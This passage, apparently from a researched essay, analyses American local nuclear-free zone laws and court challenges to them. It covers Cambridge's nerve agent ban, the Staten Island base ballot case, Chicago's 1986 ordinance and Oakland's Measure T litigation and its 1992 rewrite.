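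Arthur D. Little replied that other cities might copy the ban until the department had nowhere left to do the work. The city's commissioner called this the "domestic domino theory". The court found the argument too hypothetical, because only one other city had considered the problem. Even if many cities copied the ban, the department could still use its own military bases, where local rules would not apply.

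The court next considered the federal statutes on chemical weapons. None required anyone to do this research in Cambridge, so a company could obey both federal and city rules. Most restricted the Secretary of Defense, and the only one that limited the company's own testing concerned experiments on human subjects. This was far too little to show that Congress had reserved the whole field for federal regulation. Nor had Congress set out to encourage private research on chemical weapons. The court contrasted this with the Atomic Energy Act, which states that one of its purposes is to encourage wide participation in developing atomic energy. A city that banned nuclear work would therefore have had a harder time defending its ban on this point.

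The contracts did conflict with the ban, since the company could not perform them and obey it. But the court found no authority for treating a federal contract as federal law. If contracts had that status, the Defense Department could excuse any private firm from local health and safety rules by signing an agreement with it. The company also relied on the clause of the Constitution that forbids states to impair contracts, but the court answered that a reasonable health measure may impair them.

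The remaining question was whether the ban was reasonable. Under Massachusetts law, the company had to show that the ban had no conceivable ground. The two studies made the need for it at least "fairly debatable", which was enough to uphold it. The company had promised to keep only small amounts of the agents at the laboratory, but the court held that the commissioner could regulate the chemicals themselves without considering one user's precautions.

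Justice Lynch dissented on this last issue but did not dispute the majority's view of federal power. He pointed out that the commissioner had imposed the ban before commissioning the studies that supposedly justified it. The studies looked only at Arthur D. Little, yet they ignored its promise to use smaller quantities. They also gave no real estimate of how likely an accident was, and Lynch observed that almost anything is "not impossible". He would have required evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. His criticism has some merit, because the majority's test would uphold a ban on very little evidence. For the same reason, the ruling is better evidence of how far Massachusetts courts defer to health officials than of how dangerous the laboratory was.

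### The Staten Island naval base

New York's dispute was over the Navy's plan to base the battleship USS *Iowa* and six support ships at Staten Island. The Navy would not say, for security reasons, whether the ships would carry nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battleship-base opponents fight to let New Yorkers have their say* (1985). Opponents collected more than 100,000 signatures to put a city charter amendment on the November 1985 ballot.

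The amendment restricted the Board of Estimate, which controlled city land and had to agree to the city's budget, but it did not forbid the base itself. One clause barred the board from selling, leasing or licensing city property or streets to help develop a military base if any part of the base was meant to hold or carry nuclear weapons. A second clause barred it from approving any spending for that purpose.

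Frank Fossella and others sued to remove the question from the ballot. On October 23, the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, ruled for them in *Fossella v. Dinkins* (1985). The campaigners argued that the amendment only limited the city's voluntary help to the Navy, and that the city was using its police power to protect residents' lives and health. The judge answered that because the federal government must defend the whole country, it has the right to decide where to put its weapons without local rules designed to obstruct it.

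Within a week, the New York Appellate Division unanimously agreed in *Fossella v. Dinkins* (1985). It treated the creation of a military base as part of Congress's power to raise an army and maintain a navy. A city could not hinder the deployment of weapons because it feared for its residents, even if the fear was sincere. The judges reasoned that if every local government could restrict the bases in its territory, the federal power would be destroyed.

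The judges also rejected the distinction between obstructing the base and refusing to help it. The Navy might in theory be able to run a base without any city services, but less efficiently, and impairing a federal function was enough to invalidate a local law. They added that any state or local law that kept officials from cooperating with the federal government on national defense would violate the Constitution.

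That last statement is very broad and would be harder to defend today. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order local officers to carry out a federal regulatory program. The case was about background checks on gun buyers, not defense, so it doesn't settle what a city may refuse the Navy. But it suggests that declining to help the federal government is not always obstruction.

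On October 30, 1985, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, kept the proposed city charter amendment off the ballot in *Fossella v. Dinkins*, ruling "solely on State statutory grounds". A state law authorized every city to sell, lease or give land to the United States for military use "notwithstanding the provisions of any charter or any other statute". The amendment would have taken that power away through the city charter, which the legislature had ruled out.

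The court did not decide whether the spending clause could have stood on its own. The amendment provided that if a court struck down one part, the rest would survive, but the judges thought it inappropriate to give voters a trimmed and possibly confusing version. The campaign failed because of a few words in a state statute, and the highest court never reached the constitutional question. *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* points out that the lower courts' views on that question are therefore not binding precedent. A later judge could still find them persuasive.

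### Why the rulings differ

One possible explanation is that Cambridge was dealing with a local hazard while the New York campaigners were taking a position on defense policy. This explains much of the Massachusetts decision, since the court gave special weight to health rules and had a scientific committee's report before it. It explains less of the New York decisions, because the campaigners there also argued that they were protecting residents, and the Appellate Division held that this concern made no difference. Under that reasoning, even a detailed study of how a nuclear accident would affect Staten Island would not have saved the amendment.

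The better explanation is that Cambridge regulated a private company, while the New York amendment was aimed at a naval base. The Massachusetts court upheld the ban partly because the military could go on working at its own bases, free of local control. Under that reasoning, Cambridge could not have interfered with a base. The two results are therefore consistent. A city may be able to stop a contractor from doing dangerous work in a particular place, but it has much less room to hamper the armed forces directly.

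The two courts' reasoning still conflicts on whether to consider what other cities might do. The Massachusetts judges asked what one city's rule would do, on the evidence before them, and refused to speculate about imitators. The New York judges asked what would happen if every city had the same power, and did not consider whether the Navy could have used another port. The U.S. Supreme Court took an approach similar to New York's a few months later in *Gould*, the case on Wisconsin's purchasing ban. The choice of method can decide a case, because a city's rule will usually look harmless on its own but threatening if every city could adopt one.

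Wording also mattered, mostly for the state-law ruling. The Cambridge regulation listed five chemicals and did not mention the military, even though the only work it stopped was for the Defense Department. The New York amendment explicitly targeted military facilities for nuclear weapons, so no one could deny that it affected defense. It also listed nearly the same kinds of land transfer as the state statute that defeated it. If the drafters had restricted only city spending, they might have avoided that statute, but the Appellate Division's constitutional objection would have remained.

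These distinctions suggest that the Nuclear Free Cambridge Act, if voters had passed it, would have been harder to defend in court than the nerve agent ban. It would have helped the city that Draper was a private laboratory and that the Defense Department could, in principle, have moved the work. But guidance systems posed no obvious danger to the neighbors, and O'Connor pointed out during the campaign that nobody made or stored nuclear weapons in Cambridge. The city would have had to defend the act mainly as a stand against the arms race, without the health evidence that supported the commissioner.

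Draper could also have argued that it was much harder to replace than a nerve gas laboratory. O'Connor claimed that no organization in the world was more capable of developing such systems, and if a court had believed him, the effect on national defense would no longer have looked "speculative and indirect". The act's ban on research would also have raised the First Amendment question, which neither 1985 case involved. Draper had already said that it would try to join Harvard, MIT and others in challenging the act in federal court, where judges would not have had to follow Massachusetts's generous view of local power.

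## Chicago, 1986: a ban in a city with no known weapons work

On March 12, 1986, the Chicago city council voted unanimously for an activity ban much like the one Cambridge's voters had rejected, making Chicago the largest nuclear-free city in the country. A later survey of more than 300 local firms with federal contracts found none doing nuclear weapons work, so the ban may never have stopped anything. Chicago is therefore a useful case for judging what the American zones changed in practice, and whether it is worth banning work that nobody is doing.

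### What the ordinance required

Chicago's code gave anyone already doing nuclear weapons work two years to stop and barred everyone else from starting. Each violation carries up to 30 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the copy of the law in NuclearBan.US's *General Provisions*.

The ban is narrower than it sounds. It covers a weapon's guidance, propulsion and triggering systems only if using the weapon destroys them or makes them useless, so it applies to a missile's guidance system but not to a bomber. It covers components only if they were designed specifically for a nuclear weapon, so a Chicago factory could keep selling ordinary electronics to a missile maker. The ban exempts the federal government but not its independent contractors, which fits the line between the two 1985 court rulings.

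The ordinance also bars the city from taking part in civil defense or evacuation programs meant only for nuclear war, which the code calls "futile and dangerous". The city must post signs at City Hall and at the main entrances to the city, and by January 1988 signs were up at all three Chicago airports. Every August 6, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the city must hold an observance that includes a report from the mayor on enforcement.

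The most ambitious duty was to plan for the loss of weapons contracts. A seven-member Peace Conversion Commission was to take public testimony and work out how local plants could switch to civilian production and where their workers could find other jobs. Supporters called the ordinance the first American law to require such planning at the local level. The council repealed the clause on the commission in 2004, but the ban and the requirement for an annual report from the mayor are still in the code.

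### How it passed without business opposition

The vote came during the "Council Wars", when Mayor Harold Washington and a hostile bloc of aldermen blocked much of each other's business and unanimous votes were rare. The main organizer was Clergy and Laity Concerned, a religious peace group. Albert Donnay and Hans-Henning Averbeck of Nuclear Free America described its campaign in the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy* (1988), a quarterly that favored local involvement in foreign affairs. Clergy and Laity Concerned first researched the weapons industry quietly, with the city's help, and went public only after lining up neighborhood and religious groups. The city's Department of Economic Development supported the ordinance. Donnay and Averbeck reported that no business had objected before the vote or in the two years after it.

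Illinois governor James Thompson did object, calling the measure "stupid and un-American" and saying he had thought the people of Illinois wanted a greater share of defense spending, according to Media Burn Archive's *David Orr, Mayor for 8 Days and County Clerk for 28 Years*. "We can't build ships here," he added. A study for the U.S. Conference of Mayors later suggested that Chicago would gain more than 20,000 jobs if the federal government moved $30 billion from the military to domestic programs. But neither argument had much to do with the ordinance, which did not restrict conventional weapons work and could not change the federal budget.

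Donnay and Averbeck credited the victory to good organizing. That probably helped, but a simpler explanation is that no Chicago company had much to lose from the ban.

### The survey of contractors

The city was slow to find out whether the ban affected anyone. The mayor's office did not fill the commission until early 1987, and the commission was still early in its research when the two-year grace period ended in the spring of 1988. Any company doing weapons work therefore had to stop before the city knew whether any existed. In November 1989 the Los Angeles Times reported that Chicago was still gathering information about defense contracts and had taken no steps to enforce the law.

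*The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* concludes in a footnote that Chicago's ordinance was "wholly symbolic". It cites a Chicago Tribune article of March 30, 1990, about a formal survey of Chicago firms that worked for the federal government. More than 300 firms received the survey, though some may not have answered, and none did nuclear weapons work.

It does not identify who ran the survey, but the Peace Conversion Commission almost certainly did. In 1988 the commission had begun contacting the city's 300 or more military contractors to learn which of them the ordinance affected, and how much. It presumably asked the firms roughly that question.

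Such a survey could miss some weapons work. If the firms reported on themselves, any firm that answered yes after the grace period would have been admitting to an offense that carried jail time. A list of federal contractors would also leave out many subcontractors, such as a machine shop making missile parts for a company in another state. Michael Shuman, who edited the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's quarterly, wrote in 1988 that no national data existed on "the vast subterranean world of military subcontractors". A late survey would also miss any firm that had given up weapons work during the grace period, but this seems unlikely to have happened, because a firm that had lost contracts would have had good reason to complain. The survey makes it probable that Chicago had no major nuclear weapons contractor, but it can't rule out small suppliers.

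### Zones in places with weapons jobs

Chicago's lack of weapons work was typical of the places that became zones. In 1988 Nuclear Free America counted about 150 zones, half of them legally binding. Donnay and Averbeck said that all but one had kept out nuclear industries, but few of these places had such an industry to begin with.

By their count, only seven American campaigns between 1980 and 1987 tried to ban the work of nuclear weapons contractors already in the community. Six lost: Santa Cruz County, Santa Monica, Sonoma County and Palo Alto in California, Ann Arbor in Michigan, and Cambridge. Chicago was the only success, but the later survey suggests that it had no known weapons work to ban. If so, every campaign against an established local contractor failed until Oakland's voters approved a ban in 1988.

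In all six defeats, according to Donnay and Averbeck, supporters had put the measure on the ballot by petition, local government and business had opposed it, and weapons contractors had heavily outspent the supporters, in some cases by 25 to 1. Michael Closson, who directed the Center for Economic Conversion in California and had supported the Palo Alto measure, said voters in Cambridge and Santa Monica feared losing weapons jobs. In Sonoma County, where opponents spent more than $400,000, voters worried that the area would appeal less to high-tech companies. In Palo Alto, he said, the main concern was money the city might lose if it could not deal with companies that did nuclear work.

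A larger contest in June 1990 ended the same way. Alameda County, California, is home to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The county's voters rejected a nuclear-free zone by 145,674 to 71,047, according to the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy* (1990). Opponents spent more than $600,000, including $105,000 from General Electric, while supporters spent $55,000. Opponents also raised arguments unrelated to weapons jobs, such as the cost of a new 15-member commission and the risk that unclear wording would keep cancer patients from getting radiation treatment.

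Weapons jobs alone do not explain these votes. Fresno, California, rejected a zone in 1985 by 16,519 votes to 13,034, and Eugene, Oregon, turned one down by 70 percent to 30 in May 1990. In both cities, business groups worried less about existing weapons plants than about attracting new employers. The method of adoption also matters. Chicago's council passed its ordinance without a referendum, so opponents could not use advertising to sway a public vote. In other cities, a ban on existing weapons work might have had a better chance if the council had decided, though the council would also have heard from the employer.

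### Whether companies lost business

No company appears to have left an American city or closed a line of work because of a nuclear-free zone. Cambridge stopped a company's nerve agent research, but it used a public health regulation. Some companies lost sales because of contract rules like Takoma Park's, which Chicago's code does not contain. Takoma Park began phasing out police cars made by General Motors, a large defense contractor.

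The best-documented losses were in Marin County, California, where voters in 1986 barred the county from buying from nuclear weapons manufacturers. County departments at first got around the rule by buying their products through independent distributors. In December 1987 the county's governing board closed this loophole, and a citizen commission listed eleven manufacturers to avoid, including IBM, Ford, General Electric and Motorola. Board member Robert Roumiguiere, who could not lease a Ford sedan at public expense, asked, "What is America coming to when you can't drive a Ford?" Departments requested 59 exceptions and got 50. For their other purchases, they found different suppliers.

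The stricter rule lasted only about seven months. In August 1988 the board voted three to two to allow purchases through distributors again, and four of the five commissioners resigned. IBM and Motorola had told the county they were considering lawsuits. One county's orders probably mattered little to either company, so they may have been more concerned that other governments would adopt the rule. Marin's auditor had also cut the share of US Treasury securities in the county's portfolio from 40 percent to 4 percent, because some supporters regarded the federal government as a weapons maker. A sale of that size would have had no noticeable effect on federal borrowing.

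There is less evidence that zones kept companies away. According to Eugene's council minutes, a speaker told the council that more than half of the firms answering a Chamber of Commerce survey thought a proposed ordinance would harm their business and would not locate in the city because of it. The firms were the kind the area was trying to recruit, and the business community was particularly worried about the ordinance's wording on remote sensing and electronic communications. So a broadly worded zone can alarm companies, including some that may have had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But the survey doesn't show that any company went elsewhere, and a firm loses nothing by threatening to stay away from a city while the council is still deciding.

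### Symbol or safeguard

Critics regarded zones like Chicago's as a way for politicians to oppose nuclear war without giving anything up, and much of the evidence from Chicago supports that view. The law passed without a dissenting vote, the city took no enforcement action for more than three years, and it found nobody to enforce the law against. The city did pay for a commission and signs, but the sums were probably modest. According to council minutes from January 1987, staff in Eugene estimated that a board to oversee a zone would cost $15,000 to $45,000 a year.

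Closson thought zones were appropriate in many places but harmful where people depended on military contracts, because they divided the community and made peace activists look indifferent to workers. He also estimated that less than 20 percent of military production was related to nuclear weapons, so the zones did not cover most of the arms industry. In Palo Alto, he and other supporters had ended up reassuring voters that the measure would affect only a tiny part of local military work. He preferred laws that helped communities replace military contracts with civilian business without prohibiting anything. Chicago's ordinance combined a ban with conversion planning, but the planning had little practical use because the city had no weapons workers to retrain.

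Supporters disagreed about what a zone was for. Donnay and Averbeck said zones were meant to keep nuclear weapons and the nuclear industry out of a community, and were far less concerned with "sending a message to Washington". For them, a ban in a city without weapons work was a precaution, much as a town might ban chemical plants before anyone proposes one. In 1990 Shuman wrote that presenting zones as purely local measures was a charade, and that they were meant to raise the "moral, financial, and bureaucratic costs" of the arms race for the federal government. By his standard Chicago's ordinance achieved very little, since no one has identified any such costs that it imposed.

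The claim that a zone puts a city's opposition on record has the best support. A disarmament resolution that Chicago's council passed decades later built on the 1986 declaration, according to Northwestern University's *city leaders speak out against nuclear weapons* (2025). A resolution with no penalties might have recorded the city's opposition just as well, though a law that stays in the city code is harder to forget.

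The evidence that Chicago's zone educated residents is weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *Peace Marchers Make It to Chicago* reported that disarmament activists walking from Los Angeles to Washington drew limited public reaction during their four days in the city, five months after the vote. Their reception is a poor measure of what residents had learned, but the ordinance had not turned Chicago into a center of mass protest. Donnay and Averbeck's examples suggest that people learn more from a fight. After the defeat in Cambridge, the city's peace commission published several studies of local military spending. Chicago's organizers avoided a public fight until they had the votes, which helped the ordinance pass but probably meant that fewer people heard the arguments.

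The claim that the ban deterred weapons contractors is the hardest to test, because companies rarely announce that they have decided against a city. The threat of daily fines and jail could plausibly have had some effect, but no contractor is known to have considered Chicago and gone elsewhere.

Donnay and Averbeck argued that corporate opposition proved that companies took zones seriously. By that indirect test, Chicago's ordinance didn't worry companies, but other zones did. In March 1990 Nuclear Free America released leaked memoranda from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group whose members included the largest nuclear weapons producers. The association had lobbied the deputy defense secretary and the energy secretary for federal action to override local zone laws, and wanted an executive order from President George H. W. Bush. In the memoranda, it described the newer laws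 as "much more onerous and restrictive" than the earlier ones, which it regarded as mostly symbolic.

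## Oakland, 1988 to 1992: the ordinance the federal government took to court

Oakland, a California port on San Francisco Bay, had the weapons work in the late 1980s that Chicago lacked. According to the Los Angeles Times, a naval depot in the city stocked non-nuclear spare parts for nuclear weapons, and an Energy Department office there oversaw design work at the nearby Lawrence Livermore laboratory. Five nuclear-powered ships, including two aircraft carriers, were based in neighboring Alameda, and the Mare Island shipyard to the north serviced nuclear submarines.

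On November 8, 1988, 57 percent of Oakland's voters approved Measure T, which declared the city a nuclear-free zone. The Nuclear Free Oakland Campaign had led the petition drive. The measure applied to the federal government as well as to private companies. Ten months later the Justice Department sued Oakland, its first lawsuit against a local nuclear-free zone.

### What Measure T required

The measure began with six findings, which Christina White Nevins summarized in *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*. Most concerned health and safety. They described nuclear weapons and hazardous radioactive materials as an intolerable danger to residents, the environment and the city's economic well-being. They also stated that reactors could expose people to radioactivity, and named the nearby Rancho Seco power plant and the reactors aboard Navy ships in the bay as sources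 of the threat. Another finding stated that city investments in weapons companies supported the arms race and took funds away from human services. The last expressed a general desire to end the arms race and called on the city to use its police power.

The ordinance required nuclear weapons work in the city to stop within two years. It also banned reactors and the storage or reprocessing of hazardous radioactive materials. Anyone moving nuclear weapons or such materials on city streets or waterways had to give 45 days' notice, and the city had to hold a public hearing on the safest route, according to Oakland Wiki, a local reference site. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989) reported that the city could not buy from or invest in a nuclear weapons maker unless it had no reasonable alternative.

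The definitions made these clauses unusually broad. A "nuclear weapon" included any component, radioactive or not, whose main function was to help a weapon operate. "Nuclear weapons work" included possessing, maintaining or storing such components, as well as secret research. The spare parts in the naval depot would probably have qualified. Most importantly, a "person" could be a "governmental agency", and the measure, unlike Chicago's ordinance, did not exempt the federal government. On its plain wording, Measure T gave the Navy two years to remove weapon parts from its depot.

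### The lawsuit

Most of Oakland's politicians had not supported the measure, but in May 1989 the city notified the federal government that it would try to enforce it, which no other zone had done. The Justice Department sued on September 6, arguing that the ordinance interfered with a unified defense policy and seriously undermined the Navy's ability to supply, repair and maintain its ships in the Pacific.

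Wilson Riles, a council member who had backed the measure from the start, said the city was on "very firm ground". David Birman, who directed the Lawyer's Committee on Nuclear Policy, was less sure. He argued that international law forbids threats to use nuclear weapons, so a local ban on them must be legal, but he told the Los Angeles Times that he was "not that optimistic" about persuading an American court.

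The government relied mainly on the Constitution's war powers, the Atomic Energy Act and the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act. It also argued that the ordinance burdened interstate commerce, regulated activities on federal property, and conflicted with an executive order on classified information. The last argument probably concerned the duty to report on nuclear materials, since 45 days' public notice of a warhead shipment would reveal its timing.

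The case went to Judge Vukasin, whom President Reagan had appointed. On April 27, 1990, he heard both sides' requests for summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about the facts. He ruled for the government, and his written opinion followed on August 23. The two-year grace period had not yet ended, so the ordinance had not forced any company or agency to stop anything. No trial ever established how much weapons work Oakland had or how much trouble each clause would cause.

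### War powers

Vukasin held that the federal government's war powers invalidated the ban on weapons work, the rules on using and transporting nuclear materials, and nearly all the restrictions on city contracts and investments.

The judge reasoned that defense policy belongs to the federal government, so a city may not pass a law that hinders it. He relied on the Supreme Court's 1871 decision about control of the army and cited the New York case that had kept the Staten Island base off the ballot. He also took from the Civil War the lesson that localities with different views from the rest of the country "may not exempt themselves from the duly enacted law of the nation". He considered Oakland's ordinance "so comprehensive, so complete, so all-encompassing" that it was bound to conflict with federal authority.

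The Massachusetts ruling that let Cambridge ban nerve agent testing supported Oakland's position, but Vukasin distinguished it, reasoning that Cambridge had adopted a fairly narrow health rule. Oakland's ordinance, he wrote, expressed "a general disapproval of nuclear weapons" and was designed to change federal policy.

Vukasin's account of the ordinance's effects is less convincing. He accepted that the interference would be small and would not by itself pose an insurmountable risk to national security. In *DeCanas v. Bica* (1976), a case about state laws on immigrants, the Supreme Court had allowed local rules whose impact on an exclusive federal power was only "speculative and indirect". Vukasin nevertheless concluded that Oakland's ordinance was so broad that it would interfere with defense policy "directly and substantially". Calling the interference direct makes sense, since the ordinance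 applied to the Navy itself, but calling it substantial is hard to reconcile with his view that it would be small.

The contract and investment clauses deserved a separate analysis because they governed only the city's own money. Chuck Johnson, the director of Nuclear Free America, told MFP, the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's quarterly, that it was "pretty hard to argue" that a city had no right to decide how to spend its money. He expected an appeals court to restore at least those clauses.

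Johnson was probably too confident. The market participant doctrine concerns the Commerce Clause, but Vukasin based his decision on the war powers. The purchasing rule also looked like more than a buyer's preference, because Oakland's findings tied city contracts to the goal of ending the arms race. The Supreme Court had struck down Wisconsin's purchasing ban in *Gould* partly because the state was using it to influence conduct that federal law already governed.

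### The Atomic Energy Act and the Pacific Gas and Electric ruling

Vukasin also held that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the clauses that regulated military uses of atomic energy and the safety of nuclear development. To avoid preemption, Oakland needed to show a purpose other than protection against radiation. The most helpful precedent came from California.

In 1976 California barred its energy commission from approving new nuclear plants until the commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. No such method existed, so the law amounted to a moratorium. The utilities Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978. They argued that the state was regulating a field reserved for the federal government, contradicting federal decisions about waste, and frustrating Congress's goal of developing nuclear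 power.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the utilities in 1983. It agreed that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers expressly given to the states. A state therefore could not halt construction over safety concerns. But Congress had left states to decide, as they traditionally had, whether they needed a new power plant and whether it made economic sense.

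The outcome therefore depended on why California had acted. A state assembly committee had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Reactors kept their spent fuel in pools with limited space. If the pools filled and there was nowhere else to put the fuel, the reactors might have to shut down, leaving customers with an expensive and unreliable source of power.

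The utilities replied that the state's real motive was safety. They pointed to the moratorium's companion laws and the ballot initiative it came from, which were more clearly about safety. The justices declined to look for a hidden motive and accepted the state's "avowed economic purpose".

The other two arguments failed for related reasons. Federal regulators had kept licensing reactors despite the waste problem, but this meant only that they considered the plants safe, not that the plants were a good investment. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs", and it had left the states enough authority for nuclear development to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

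This ruling did not save Oakland's ordinance, partly because of the city's own findings. Measure T mentioned economic well-being, but it also warned repeatedly about radiation. A court that accepts lawmakers' stated economic purpose would presumably also accept their stated concern about radiation. Unlike California's legislators, who had kept safety out of the official reasons for their moratorium, Oakland's drafters had made it one of their main arguments.

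Oakland was also using a different kind of authority from California, which was deciding what sort of power plants its utilities should build. Measure T's reactor ban had nothing to do with the price or reliability of electricity, and it defined reactors broadly enough to include those on Navy ships. The Supreme Court had warned that a state could not regulate how a nuclear plant was built or operated, even for reasons unrelated to safety. The California case also did not concern weapons, so it did not help Oakland defend the clauses on military work.

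A dispute over a small reactor at Columbia University was closer to Oakland's situation. New York City required a municipal health certificate before a reactor could operate, and its health commissioner refused to issue one because of possible radiation releases. The city defended the rule as ordinary land-use regulation. *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (1979), in the Environmental Law Reporter, recounts that a federal judge rejected this defense. It notes that the city itself described the rule as a way to review reactors' effects on public health.

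Nevins criticized Vukasin for citing two cases on this issue without explaining how the ordinance regulated nuclear safety or considering whether the city had other, permissible purposes. Her complaint is fair, because *Pacific Gas and Electric* made purpose central. But a fuller analysis would probably have reached the same result for the bans on reactors and on storing radioactive materials.

### Hazardous cargo, and the clauses that survived

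The transport rules looked easier to defend, because the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act left room for some local rules and Oakland had required notice of shipments instead of banning them. But the federal Department of Transportation had already considered whether Oakland's rules were compatible with the Act, in one of the "inconsistency rulings" it then issued on state and local rules. PHMSA's *Inconsistency Rulings*, a list kept by the federal agency for pipeline and hazardous materials safety, dates the Oakland ruling to March 14, 1990, about six weeks before the hearing.

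The department found Oakland's transport provisions inconsistent with the Act, and Vukasin cited its ruling. *The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act*, a survey of decisions from this period, describes how a city, very likely Oakland, tried to ban radioactive shipments broadly through a "Nuclear Free" zone. The survey reports that the department found that law inconsistent "in all respects", while more balanced local rules on such shipments had more success.

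Nevins thought that Oakland had only required adequate notice and had not prohibited the military from doing anything. She was right that the ordinance did not formally ban shipments passing through, but a 45-day wait and a public hearing could make many of them impossible, especially if every city along a route imposed the same conditions. The separate ban on storage might also have affected cargo that had to wait at the port.

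Two minor clauses, one on the city's investments in US Treasury securities and one requiring signs at the city boundary, remained in force because the government had not challenged them. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of what else a court would have allowed.

### Could another judge have upheld it?

Nevins believed the outcome depended largely on which legal theory the judge chose. She argued that even an equally broad ordinance might survive if a judge accepted the city's use of its police power as legitimate and was reluctant to find preemption, an approach she took from the Cambridge nerve agent case. The military could still produce weapons elsewhere, use its own facilities, and ship materials through Oakland after giving notice, so a judge might regard the effect on national defense as incidental.

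Measure T, as written, applied to the military's own facilities. Nevins assumed that the ordinance would not affect work there, yet she also named the missing federal exemption as a reason the measure might be unconstitutional. A judge who wanted to uphold the ordinance would have had to narrow it by adding an exemption that the voters had not approved.

The concentration of military bases around Oakland gave residents more reason to worry about an accident, but it also strengthened the government's case for overriding them. The Massachusetts court had seen no reason why nerve agent research had to take place in Cambridge. The Navy could not as easily move its supply routes away from the Oakland bases, and Nevins conceded that a court might consider the city "uniquely suited" to a military nuclear presence.

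Nevins suggested that the end of the Cold War might help future zones, because courts sometimes allow the government less freedom in peacetime. She cited a 1964 appeals court decision that the federal government could not use its war powers to desegregate public schools. That case is a weak comparison, because running schools is not part of national defense in the way that supplying the Navy is. She also discussed an argument from three lawyers who had advised on Marin County's ordinance. They claimed that nuclear weapons do not provide a "common defense", since using them could make the planet uninhabitable. Nevins recognized that a court was unlikely to accept this, because it would mean overruling the government's judgment about how to defend the country.

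Her argument is more persuasive when applied to individual clauses. A judge who followed the Massachusetts approach might have upheld a ban on weapons work by private companies on private land, at least if the city had evidence of a local danger. The contract rule might have survived too. Vukasin gave these possibilities little attention because he treated the ordinance's breadth as its main defect.

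### The appeal that never reached the merits

The city council first decided to appeal, and Riles was confident of overturning much of the ruling, but by late September 1990 the city had decided not to appeal. Nevins remarked that such litigation is expensive, and most of the city's politicians had not wanted the ordinance in the first place.

The measure's sponsors then tried to appeal on their own. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. City of Oakland* (1992) explains why they failed. Nuclear Free Oakland, Inc. and Steven Bloom, a principal author of the ordinance, had asked early in the case to join it as parties. Nobody opposed the request, and the federal government later conceded that they had been entitled to join. But the judge did not rule on it at first and let them file only a friend-of-the-court brief. On March 26, 1990, he issued an order scheduling a hearing for argument "by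 the parties". At that hearing, on April 27, he told the sponsors that he considered the March order a denial of their request.

The sponsors waited for the final judgment before appealing. The appeals court held that they should have immediately challenged the denial of their request to join the case. After the judgment, they could also have asked the trial judge for permission to join in order to appeal. They did neither, so they never became parties, and only parties may appeal. In March 1992 the court dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction without considering whether Measure T was constitutional.

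Oakland Wiki is therefore wrong to cite this decision as the one that invalidated the measure. The decision, usually cited as 958 F.2d 300, is about when someone outside a lawsuit may appeal. The Ninth Circuit used it in *Kersting v. United States* (1996), for example, to dismiss another late appeal. No appeals court ever reviewed Vukasin's reasoning, so his opinion is a much weaker precedent than a Ninth Circuit ruling would have been.

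The episode also exposed a weakness of lawmaking by ballot. Voters could pass an ordinance over the objections of city politicians, but then had to depend on those politicians to defend it in court. The sponsors might have avoided this problem if they had responded sooner when the judge refused to let them join the case.

Johnson suspected that the lawsuit was meant to deter other cities from creating new zones. He doubted that the government would sue the existing ones, because there were about 170. The ruling did not stop the movement at once. In June 1990, less than six weeks after the hearing, voters in Nevada County, California, approved a zone by 53 percent to 47. But Johnson's advice became more cautious. He told MFP that campaigners should put only very simple measures that they knew had broad support on the ballot, and should expect their opponents to outspend them.

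### The 1992 ordinance

On June 30, 1992, the Oakland city council voted nine to none to replace Measure T with Ordinance 11478, which reaffirmed the city's commitment to peace "to the extent legally permissible" (City of Oakland, 1992). The council kept most of the same subjects but changed how the city dealt with each of them, apparently in response to the lawsuit.

The new ordinance generally exempts the federal and state governments. It also exempts the Port of Oakland, the school district, the housing authority and the city's retirement systems. Weapons work needs no city permission on federal or state land. Elsewhere it requires a permit from the city manager, who must consider the site's distance from earthquake faults and homes and how easily emergency crews could reach it. The manager may grant a permit only if the benefit to Oakland's residents clearly outweighs the risk. Few weapons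 contractors could meet that test, so the ordinance comes close to banning private weapons work, though it resembles an ordinary land-use rule.

The transport clause replaces the 45-day notice with designated routes on city streets. It does not apply to state or interstate highways, which carry much of the traffic through any large city. The city manager must ask known transporters, including the federal government, to use the designated routes at set times. The manager must also report shipments to the council, in advance where practicable.

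Oakland replaced its reactor ban with a requirement to send a letter of opposition. If anyone proposes a reactor in the city, the city manager must tell the responsible state and federal agencies that Oakland "strongly opposes" it, citing earthquakes, population density and possible economic harm. The Atomic Energy Act is hardly an obstacle to such a letter, because the letter doesn't regulate anything.

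City policy on contracts is to "minimize" spending on the products of nuclear weapons makers. In sealed bidding, companies that are not weapons makers get a 5 percent preference, which helps them win against a slightly cheaper weapons maker. The council can waive the preference on major bids if it would cost the city $10,000 or more, and the preference does not apply if the purchase's funder prohibits it.

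The rule is stricter for professional services and for purchases with only one supplier. Above certain amounts, these contracts must go to companies that don't make weapons, unless the city finds that it has no reasonable alternative or that the alternative would cost too much. For contracts that go before the council, "too much" means an extra $10,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less. Takoma Park's code has no such fixed limit.

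Oakland also may not make new investments in weapons makers. It had two years to sell its existing ones, unless selling them would cause substantial losses.

The changes answer some of the judge's objections better than others. The federal exemption removes the most direct conflict with the Navy, and the permit system gives the city local reasons for refusing weapons work. But the new ordinance again restricts contracts and investments, a subject on which the city had just lost under the war powers. The preamble also calls spending on weapons makers an affront to "public morality", so a challenger could still argue that the city was expressing disapproval of federal policy. The federal government does not appear to have challenged the new ordinance, perhaps because the city had stopped trying to regulate federal facilities.

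### The surveillance contractor

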